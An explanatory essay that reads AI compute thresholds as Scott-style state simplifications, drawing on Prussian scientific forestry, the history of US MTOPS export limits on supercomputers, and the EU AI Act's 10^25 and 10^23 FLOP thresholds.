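# Compute caps and capability thresholds as state simplifications

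## State simplifications and the numbers used to govern AI

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on a few measurable quantities. Their rules refer to the number of arithmetic operations a company used to train a model, the speed of a chip, a score on a test of dangerous abilities, or a product's licensing category. Officials use these measures because they can check them, but their underlying concern is that somebody will use a model to design a pathogen or break into a power grid, or that a model will act in ways nobody intended.

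In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott (1998) called reduced descriptions of this kind state simplifications. He compared them to abridged maps, which show only the parts of a society that interest an official. Because officials act on their maps with the force of law, the society often comes to resemble the map. On Scott's account, calling a number in an AI law a state simplification is not an accusation, at least not unless several further conditions hold. It can sound like one because much of the book concerns plans that went terribly wrong, such as Soviet collectivization and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into villages.

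### Legibility and the conditions for disaster

Early modern rulers, Scott writes, had poor records of who their subjects were, what land those subjects held and what it yielded, and local custom made such things hard to record. In eighteenth-century France the *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. Villagers understood their own measures, but a tax official in the capital could not add up quantities recorded in different ones. Over several centuries states imposed permanent surnames, uniform weights, population registers and cadastral maps, which record who owns each plot of land. They were seeking what Scott calls legibility, the degree to which officials can see and record an activity from a distance.

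He says the facts this work produces have at least five characteristics. They are interested facts, since officials record only what bears on their own purposes. They are nearly always documentary, in words or figures, and typically static. Most are aggregate. They are also standardized, because officials can add up or compare only cases they have put on a common scale. Officials make such facts in three steps. They fix a unit, classify each case under it, and total the results to get something nobody knew before, such as the number of farms in a given size class.

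Scott does not think state simplifications are stupid, and says that officials often handle the simplified facts with great sophistication. He adds that it makes no sense to complain that a map lacks detail unless it omits information necessary to its function. Because every number in an AI rule is crude, a better test is whether the number omits information the rule needs to work.

What turns simplification into catastrophe is a combination of four elements, and Scott holds that a full-fledged disaster needs all four. The administrative ordering of nature and society, meaning the simplifications themselves, provides the capacity. High modernism provides the desire; by this Scott means a "muscle-bound" confidence that experts can redesign society from the centre on scientific principles. An authoritarian state, willing and able to use its full coercive power, provides the determination. A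 prostrate civil society, often the product of war, revolution or economic collapse, leaves nobody in a position to resist. (In his third chapter Scott restates the recipe with three elements, treating administrative ordering and high modernism as one. The substance hardly changes.)

By themselves, the simplifications are ordinary tools of government, and welfare programmes need them as much as tyrannies do. Scott gives the example of a map showing one dot for every ten Jewish residents of Amsterdam. The city's statistics office produced it from city records in May 1941 to serve the purposes of the Nazi occupiers. Scott observes that the same legibility could in principle have helped officials feed those people.

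Scott also uses practical local knowledge to explain why the great plans failed even by the planners' own standards. He calls it mētis, a Greek word he uses for the know-how that people acquire only by doing a thing. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, workers can bring production nearly to a halt by following the rulebook to the letter, because production depends on habits and improvisations that no rulebook contains. A planner who suppresses this know-how destroys something the plan relies on.

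The political scientist David Laitin objected to the diagnosis because an author who can pick cases from all of history will easily find ones that confirm it. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought that collectivization failed because of bad incentives, not neglect of local knowledge. Hardin's point has some force for AI, where the regulated companies have good lawyers and a lot of money at stake.

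### The counted forest

Scott's model case is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Wood was growing scarce, and the crown wanted to know how much revenue its forests could yield each year. Until then, foresters had divided a forest into roughly equal plots and cut one plot a year, assuming that equal areas held equal amounts of wood, which was often wrong.

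Johann Gottlieb Beckmann used a more exact method on a surveyed sample plot. His assistants walked abreast through the trees with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size class, and tagged every tree with the nail for its size. They then subtracted the nails left in the boxes from the number they had started with to get a full inventory of the plot. Mathematicians calculated the saleable wood in a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, of each size class. With tables of these values and some field tests, a forester could estimate the stock, growth and yield of an entire forest.

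The tables covered commercial timber and firewood. They left out the foliage villagers used as fodder and thatch, the fruit, the bark for medicines and tanning, and the sap for resin. They also left out grazing, hunting, charcoal making, and almost every plant, insect and bird without a market price.

The standard tree began as a calculating device, and it gave foresters a partial but quite useful description of the forest. They then changed the forest to fit that description. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted whole tracts at the same time in straight rows. Norway spruce, a hardy, fast-growing tree with valuable wood, became the staple, replacing old forests that had been about three-quarters broadleaf. A fairly unskilled crew could now look after a stand by following a few written rules.

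The first planting was, in Scott's words, "a resounding success". It reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply, raised the return on forest land and shortened the time between planting and felling, but peasants lost their grazing, food and medicines. The second planting did badly. A forestry account that Scott quotes puts the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce, and says the damage took about a century to show clearly. Without dead wood and litter, the soil had grown thinner. Pests that specialized in spruce had plenty of it, and storms flattened the trees, which were all the same age. The first generation had apparently grown so well because it was living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Foresters responded with nest boxes for owls and woodpeckers and with ant colonies that schoolchildren tended, but they kept planting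 a single species.

The trouble came from soil processes that the timber depended on but nobody had counted. Nothing in this story suggests that Beckmann's assistants miscounted. The trouble also came late, because a single crop of trees might take eighty years to mature. Foresters could have pointed to a lifetime of excellent results, which would have been poor evidence that the omissions were harmless.

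When Scott moves from forests to taxes, he notes that the parable is limited because taxpayers, unlike trees, are political actors. They responded to the crown's assessors with flight, quiet evasion and occasional revolt. AI developers and chip makers are like taxpayers in this respect.

### A stand-in for danger

Timber can be measured directly, but nobody can directly observe the danger of an AI model, because that danger depends only partly on the model itself. It also depends on who gets hold of the model and what they want, whether the technology helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. An official who must set each company's obligations before any harm occurs therefore needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Case-by-case expert judgement might be better informed, but companies cannot easily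 plan around judgements they have not yet received, and governments that distrust each other cannot easily verify them.

How good the proxy has to be depends on what officials do with it. They can use a number as a filter, to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. They can use it as a trigger that imposes certain duties on companies that cross it, as the European Union does at 10^25 operations. They can ban everything above it, as proposals for an international cap on training compute would. Or they can use it to define licensing categories, as American export rules do for chips, where a product's performance helps determine whether the seller needs a license.

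A threshold that catches a harmless model wastes some of an evaluator's time if it is used as a filter, but prevents the model from being built if it is used as a ban. Heim and Koessler (2024) sensibly conclude in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less definitive the requirements that regulators attach to it should be. They would use a count of training operations to decide which models get scrutiny, and tests of a model's abilities to decide which safeguards it ultimately needs. Environmental regulators in the United States already work in roughly this way. They first check whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration, and carry out a thorough ecological risk assessment only if it does.

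### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A limit on chip speed does not limit training compute, because enough slow chips, or slow chips given enough time, can reach any total.

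For a language model, developers can estimate the total before they switch anything on:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values in the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments the model learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter, takes about four. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) treats the formula as the common approximation, and *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, still uses it.

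Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the training compute that Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At the A100's rated speed, that much computation would take about 200,000 chip-weeks, or 20,000 chips running for ten weeks. The real figure would be higher because chips do not sustain their rated speed.

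An official can check that sum by hand, but the inputs leave more room for choice than the formula suggests. Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, whereas the later Chinchilla study counted every parameter. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and *UberWeb* counts only those active parameters.

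The compute total also depends on which stages of training are counted. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, or pre-training. They estimated in 2024 that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pre-trained model, usually added around 1 percent to the total and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model can therefore become much more capable with little change in its compute total.

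Training compute fits Scott's list of characteristics fairly well. It is documentary and standardized, and it records the one feature of a model that interests the official. It is also static, which matters because developers keep improving the model after the pre-training total is fixed. Only "aggregate" fits loosely, because the count sums the operations behind one model, whereas Scott mostly means sums over a population.

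### Why officials chose compute

The case for compute starts from an empirical regularity. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, roughly its average error in predicting the next token, falls as a power of the resources that go into training. Where data is the limiting factor they fitted

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

with D_c a constant, so that each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by 2^−0.095, or about 0.94. They fitted the same form of equation to compute. Relationships like these, which researchers call scaling laws, are the reason for expecting a model with ten times the compute to be more capable.

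Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk indirectly. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Larger models did worse on some tasks, at least for a while, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly even though loss declines smoothly. They call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" but still recommend it as the best initial filter available.

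Their reasons are largely practical. Compute is quantifiable and easy to calculate. It is also hard for a developer to reduce the figure without weakening the model, if it uses the same training methods, whereas it could contrive a lower benchmark score and leave the model just as capable. Companies also know the figure in advance, because they plan training runs that cost millions of dollars. Officials can therefore require protection against theft, for instance, before the model exists, which they could not do on the basis of a capability test.

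Compute's remaining advantage is that it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the other ingredients of AI, namely data, algorithms and talent. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost. A chip works for one user at a time, sits in a building that draws a lot of electricity, and comes from a supply chain with very few companies at key stages. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for the more advanced chips in 2020. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A government that wants to know who could train a very large model therefore has only a few places to look. Cloud companies can also confirm how much compute a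 customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design.

Runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated the chip rental for a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, and for 10^25 at about $7 million, so a threshold in that range spares students and most start-ups. This protection weakens over time because, on the figures they cite, the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

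Nearly all of these arguments are about legibility, and only the scaling laws connect compute with danger. An official who counts operations is therefore in a weaker position than the Prussian forester. Beckmann counted what the crown wanted, but the official is using operations to estimate danger, and may be wrong about it from the start even if the count is perfect.

### Gaming, efficiency gains and blindness

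In April 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball used Scott's idea of legibility to argue against compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote that policymakers caught off guard by generative AI needed some way to make it legible and quickly settled on compute. His objection is that compute is a cost, so AI developers already want to use less of it for any given result, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. American banking law, by contrast, regulates banks differently according to their size, but banks generally want to grow despite any distortions this causes.

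Ball thought this left policymakers with two poor options. If they keep raising the threshold to match the largest models, the rules cover only the biggest companies, which he believed already took safety seriously, while smaller developers soon reach the same abilities below the threshold. If they leave the threshold alone, cheaper computing eventually brings much of the industry under supervision. He preferred adapting existing law and developing voluntary technical standards and better safety-testing practices.

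Developers do have a reason to cut computing costs, but that doesn't show that the most advanced models will escape a compute threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010, even though every developer had the same reason to economize. The leading companies evidently spent their savings on larger models. Efficiency gains do let other developers match the previous year's capabilities while staying below the threshold, which is a real but separate problem.

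One of Ball's examples is also weaker than it looks, because it compares parameters rather than training compute. He cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters, but by the formula above, compute also depends on the number of training tokens. *UberWeb* lists two models with 8 billion parameters each, and one took about 2.4 times as much training compute as the other because its developers used 36 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

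Ball would still keep reporting requirements at the compute frontier, which puts him closer to Heim and Koessler than his title suggests. All three agree that officials can use a count of operations to decide where to look, but they differ over how many duties should follow from it.

Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as natural progress, not circumvention. Both can bring a model of the same ability below the threshold, but they call for different remedies. Officials can respond to natural progress by revising the number, while gaming, in which someone changes the measured quantity without changing the danger, calls for tighter definitions and enforcement. For example, Ball describes a technique for merging existing models into a better one with very little new computation. Whether the merged model counts as large depends entirely on whether the rule includes the compute used to train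 its components.

Gaming is the classic case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, coined it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had picked out measures of the money supply that seemed to move predictably with the rest of the economy, and had begun to set policy by them. *Goodhart's Law* (2018) reproduces Goodhart's account, in which some weakening of these relationships was to be expected after the oil shock, but they broke down worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He remarked, intending it as a humorous aside, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

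The term "Goodhart's law" now covers more than Goodhart's original observation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that it refers to several distinct failures. AI would become more efficient even without regulation, so efficiency gains are at most a partial case of what Goodhart noticed. Blindness is not a case of it, because a number omits whatever it doesn't measure even before anyone puts pressure on it.

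Blindness is the failure that most resembles the spruce forest. Sastry and colleagues note that governing by compute can miss narrow, specialized models that need little of it but may still have dangerous capabilities. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, addressed this gap for biology because people had already recognized the risk there. It set the general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations and a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences such as DNA.

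## American export limits on computer speed from the 1990s to 2006

In 1991, some three decades before American officials wrote thresholds for AI models, the Commerce Department began using a single number, a speed rating, to decide which high-performance computers a company needed a license to export. The rating was in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of speed like FLOP/s. Officials wanted to keep fast machines from buyers in countries such as Russia and China who might use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes or develop submarines and aircraft. They could check a computer's rating before it left the country, even though they could not see how the buyer would eventually use it.

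In 1992 an exporter needed a license for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2002 the limit for sales to China and Russia was 190,000, and in 2006 the government stopped using the unit.

### What the rating measured

A computer's rating was formally called its composite theoretical performance. Chip makers calculated an MTOPS figure for each processor, and computer companies then calculated one for each system. A processor's figure depended mostly on its clock rate, the number of cycles the processor completes each second, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The rating of a machine with several processors could be close to the sum of their individual ratings. In August 2000 the industry expected to sell a chip rated at 6,100 MTOPS within months, and a computer with four of these chips was expected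 to reach about 24,000 MTOPS.

The rating left out how long a processor waits for data from memory, how fast data moves inside the machine, and how the processors connect to each other. Experts from government, industry and universities met in December 1997 to review the measure and found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of up to two. The Commerce Department's technical advisers warned that the rules would therefore treat equally capable machines differently.

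The link from speed to military danger was looser still. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, list the ratings of computers that supported various military uses. Some of them are:

| Military use | MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Design of a strike aircraft | 4,000 to 6,000 |
| Nuclear blast simulation | 10,457 to 21,125 |
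| Submarine design | 21,125 and above |
| Three-dimensional modelling and shock physics for nuclear weapons | 46,000 to 76,000 |
| Signal processing for multi-line towed arrays | above 120,000 |

These figures look more exact than they are. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. Simulating nuclear explosions also requires data from real tests, which few countries have. Defense Department officials told GAO that the speed people use for a problem depends on the speed they have available, so these figures partly reflect which machines American laboratories owned.

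### A floor and a ceiling

The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a study of where to set the limit. In *Building on the Basics*, written for Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that the policy makes sense only if some problems of great importance to national security require fast computers, some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems, and the computers have features that let a government control them.

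From these premises they derived a lower and an upper bound for the limit. The floor is the speed below which control is hopeless, because companies make the machines in large numbers, the machines are small, and too many dealers sell them. The ceiling is the speed required by the least demanding important military use that still lies above the floor. If F is the floor, C the ceiling and L the limit, a workable limit satisfies

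F ≤ L ≤ C

A limit below F burdens exporters without stopping buyers, and a limit above C allows the export of machines that a military use requires. Officials can choose a point between F and C according to how cautious they want to be.

For mid-1995 Goodman and his co-authors put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Above it they found a group of research and development uses starting at about 7,000. A group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. They also forecast how fast the floor would rise:

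| Date | Floor, in MTOPS | Military uses above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000 to 5,000 | Both groups |
| Late 1996 or 1997 (forecast) | about 7,500 | Military operations, from about 10,000; the research group now starts below the floor |
| Before 2000 (forecast) | over 16,000 | Only the more demanding uses; both groups now start below the floor |

The ceiling moves too. Once the floor has passed one use, the next most demanding use becomes the ceiling, so the band closes for good only when nothing worth protecting is left above the floor. That had not quite happened by 1998, when the follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer), concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer easily found military uses for fast computers, but they struggled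 to find one that mattered enormously, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that the lack of a controllable machine would seriously hold back.

In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO objected that the first study lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. The Stanford researchers largely agreed with the second objection. In 1998 they wrote that they had asked the national security agencies which countries could make productive use of fast computers, and for what, but had received few answers. The test was logically sound, but nobody had the facts needed to apply one of its three premises.

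### Seven increases

The rules that President Clinton announced in October 1995 drew heavily on *Building on the Basics*. Commerce put them into force the following January. They sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Buyers in tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license, while tier 4 countries such as Iran and Libya could buy essentially nothing. Most of the later argument concerned tier 3, which had 50 members in 1996, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. Without a license, civilian buyers in tier 3 could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers could get machines of up to 2,000. The civilian limit was at about the ceiling of the Stanford band, but the military limit was well below the floor, so by the study's own reasoning the government could not enforce the military limit.

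The levels below come from GAO and from McLoughlin and Fergusson. The first two rows predate the tiers, and the figures from 1996 on apply to civilian buyers in tier 3.

| Date | License needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (military buyers too) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
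| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The government did not change the limit for three and a half years after January 1996. If the Stanford forecast was right, the floor had risen above the limit by the end of 1997, and nobody could enforce the limit for at least the next year and a half. The government then raised it five times in two and a half years.

As early as 1991, a contributor to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* argued in an appendix that static thresholds for supercomputers were already obsolete, and suggested indexing them to the state of the art. Goodman and colleagues wanted a review at least every twelve months, and complained that the government tended to put reviews off until pressure from industry had built up.

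Congress slowed the system through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify Commerce before shipping a machine above a separate notification level to a tier 3 country. Any increase in that level took effect only six months after the President had justified it to Congress. So when Clinton raised the license level to 28,000 in August 2000, the notification level stayed at 12,500 until late February 2001, by which time he had already announced a license level of 85,000.

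Faster revision created a different problem, because officials increasingly based the limit only on the speed of widely available computers. In August 2000, for example, the administration chose 28,000 MTOPS because industry expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available early in 2001. The law required the President to address every potential military use of the computers newly freed from control. The 1998 Stanford study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on computers between 20,000 and 28,000. GAO found that the President's report covered 22 of the 172 and did not assess what any of them meant for national security.

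In a later policy statement, *High Performance Computers*, Commerce committed to reviewing the levels every six months so that mass-market products would stay free of controls. That is a sensible aim for a trade ministry, but a limit that rises with the market reflects what officials believe they can still stop and no longer indicates much about danger. By 2002, according to Defense Department figures, computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 met 98 percent of the American military's computing requirements.

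### Clusters of ordinary machines

Clusters undermined the measure itself, whereas faster processors alone might only have forced officials to keep updating it. A cluster is a set of ordinary computers that work as a single system through a network and shared software. The export rule rated machines one at a time, so a buyer could import a hundred computers below the limit and connect them into a system well above it.

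Commerce's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President set in August 2000. The clusters GAO pictured included one at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers. The necessary software was widely available, some of it free on the internet. The Livermore analysts wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

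GAO used the 70,000 MTOPS figure to show that the controls were ineffective, but in the same report it rejected MTOPS as a measure of clusters. Multiplying one machine's rating by the number of processors overstates a cluster's speed, because the processors lose time handing out tasks and exchanging intermediate results. The Livermore analysts thought that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel computers. A cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was therefore probably less useful to a weapons designer than a single manufactured machine with the same rating, although the overall trend was still clear.

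Nobody found a substitute that solved the problem. Commerce's advisers considered three:

- Counting processors would have been simpler, and officials would not have had to revise the limit each time chips improved. But computer scientists did not agree on what counted as a processor.
- Measuring power consumption relative to performance and the size of the box gave different results for equally capable machines in different boxes.
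- A standard benchmark called Linpack measured real performance, but the score changed with the operating system. Industry representatives also warned that designers could get around the intent of any benchmark the government picked, which is Goodhart's law in its plainest form.

All three proposals rated individual machines, so none of them dealt with clustering.

Other experts proposed tying the limit to the list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. A machine would need a license if it was fast enough to rank, say, 500th. This would at least have kept the limit up to date without a presidential decision each time. Controlling network equipment would have addressed clusters directly, but manufacturers around the world already sold it cheaply. Some Defense Department officials wanted to stop controlling ordinary machines and control only the specialized supercomputers that could solve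 problems no cluster could handle. The worldwide market for those was about 300 a year, few enough for officials to realistically track.

Any fixed limit on computer speed would have become outdated as hardware improved, much as the cost of reaching a fixed AI capability falls today. Indexing the limit could have solved that problem. But the MTOPS rule would still have failed, because it assumed that computing power came in single machines, which stopped being true during the 1990s.

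### Did the controls delay anyone?

GAO concluded in 2000 that the system was ineffective, and Commerce and Defense generally agreed with its findings on clusters and on MTOPS. The controls could still have been useful, since a limit that fails to keep computing power from a determined government can make it slower and more expensive to get. Goodman and his co-authors counted that as a benefit because the United States gains when potential adversaries face more cost, effort and uncertainty in acquiring technology than Americans do.

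Officials at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster of computers was harder to operate than to build. A manufacturer's software scheduled hundreds of jobs and moved data between processors, disks and archives. Without it, staff had to do that work by hand, though this mattered less in countries such as China and India, where skilled labour was cheap. Some problems also cannot be divided among separate computers working at the same time, including certain battlefield applications that need an immediate answer.

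The delay argument became important in January 2002, when President Bush raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. His administration justified the increase by predicting that 32-processor Intel Itanium servers, whose speed approached the new limit, would be widely available early that year. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO contacted the ten companies named in the President's report. Only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Several of the others told GAO they had no plans to, because there was no software or market for it. The prediction had come from the industry, whose lobby group had asked for the increase in a letter the previous August. Commerce had not done a formal study of its own.

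Until 1999, the government had been too slow to raise the limit. In 2002, it raised the limit before the market required it, relying on the word of companies that wanted to sell computers. Companies put their pressure on the process for revising the limit, which was much easier to influence than the limit itself, so nobody had to disguise a computer or manipulate its rating.

The State Department replied that the gaps in the justification did not matter because clustering had made fast computers impossible to control. GAO cited an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, which concluded that a cluster's capabilities are not comparable to those of a stand-alone machine. GAO believed the increase would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build. A 2001 Department of Energy report had judged that computers would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers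 starting at an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS, far below either limit.

GAO called the controls ineffective in 2000 and then objected when the President loosened them. These positions are compatible if the controls delayed access to the capability without permanently denying it to anyone. Neither side could put a figure on the delay, because Defense had not completed the studies of national security impact that Congress had ordered. The commercial stakes were small, at least at the top of the range. In 2001 Commerce received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for sales to China.

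Some buyers also evaded the limits outright. After the United States refused several exports for nuclear-related purposes, Russia obtained 16 IBM computers and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. McLoughlin and Fergusson also describe a Sun Microsystems computer that turned up at a Chinese military research institute in 1997, reportedly through a Hong Kong distributor that had no license. It went back to the United States. In both cases the rating was accurate and the rule classified the machine correctly, but officials did not know where computers went after the sale. By early 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections in China, where the government decided when inspectors could visit.

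### Adjusted peak performance

By 2001 GAO, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Defense Science Board had all called for an end to MTOPS. In his last days in office, Clinton said he would rather end the computer controls entirely because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1998 act required him to keep them. In 2002 the Commerce Department held that it could not replace MTOPS either unless Congress changed the law, so the administration kept using a measure that its own experts considered invalid. Defenders of MTOPS thought an imperfect common yardstick was better than none.

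The replacement came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum in which 33 countries (as of 2002) coordinated export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The United States had strained the forum in 2002 by raising its own limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the other members' limits remained at 28,000. In December 2005 the members agreed on a new measure, adjusted peak performance, which is the adjusted peak rate at which a computer adds and multiplies floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, based on a trillion such operations per second.

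The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the measure into American rules on April 24, 2006. In 2004, according to BIS, exporters had to report licensed shipments to tier 3 countries of computers above 190,000 MTOPS. After the amendment, the reporting threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops.

Counting only 64-bit floating-point operations tied the rating more closely to scientific simulation, but it still measured theoretical peak speed. Critics quoted by McLoughlin and Fergusson had objected before the change that moving to teraflops would replace one relative measure of speed with another and would not address the larger problem of fast-changing technology. The US government kept the approach, and its current limits on AI chips for China also start from a rating of processing speed.

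## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The American export rules rated machines one at a time, so buyers could get around them by linking machines into clusters. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, instead counts the operations used to train a model. A developer that spreads its training over thousands of modest machines gets roughly the same total as one that uses a few fast ones.

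The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Systemic risk means, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The resulting duties fall on the model's provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, wherever it is based.

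### From the count to the duties

The legal test in the EU's AI Act is about capability, and compute is evidence for it. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also belongs there if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. 10^25 appears only in the article's second paragraph, as grounds for presuming high-impact capabilities.

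In principle, benchmarks could establish those capabilities directly, but the Commission must first specify which ones in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take the view that until it does so, only compute can trigger a provider's duty to notify. At least as of July 2025, then, compute was the only automatic trigger in a scheme formally based on capability.

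A provider has to estimate its model's total training compute before the main training run begins. It reports the figure to two significant digits, with its method, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent. A provider can therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that actually uses 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will, so the Commission can learn of a model before it exists.

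The provider may argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and making the argument does not suspend its duties. Under the guidelines, it can cite actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It cannot cite its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with strong safeguards still poses the risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it notifies the provider.

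The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four additional duties for providers in the systemic-risk class:

- They evaluate the model with standardized methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- They assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from its development, sale or use.
- They track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
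- They protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

Providers of openly licensed models also lose the paperwork exemptions they would have below the threshold. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the text, these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also lists the number of users and access to tools. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new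 reasons.

The duties apply as soon as a model passes 10^25 operations, but for a model below that threshold they apply only after the Commission has noticed it, assessed it and told the provider of its decision.

### A second threshold and the rules for counting

The Act's basic duties, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, apply to every general-purpose model. The Act defines that category in words, and the Commission wanted a condition that small developers could check easily. The Commission's guidelines therefore treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

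The figure came from a recital, one of the explanatory clauses at the front of the Act, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters should count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of about that size. But the two criteria can conflict. Under the formula from the first section, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens meets the recital's criterion but comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the compute figure. A model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens is too small for the recital's criterion but comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, above the compute figure.

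The Commission proposed a different value in its public consultation. It changed that value after deciding that the models below 10^23 in its sample were unrepresentative, because universities and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. So it chose which developers to cover and then adjusted the threshold to match. That seems reasonable for a filter, but it means 10^23 doesn't mark a natural boundary between general and narrow models.

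The guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions. A system that only transcribes speech does not count as a general-purpose model even at 10^24 FLOP, but an unusually versatile model below 10^23 does. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research organization Epoch AI had by the time the guidelines appeared identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

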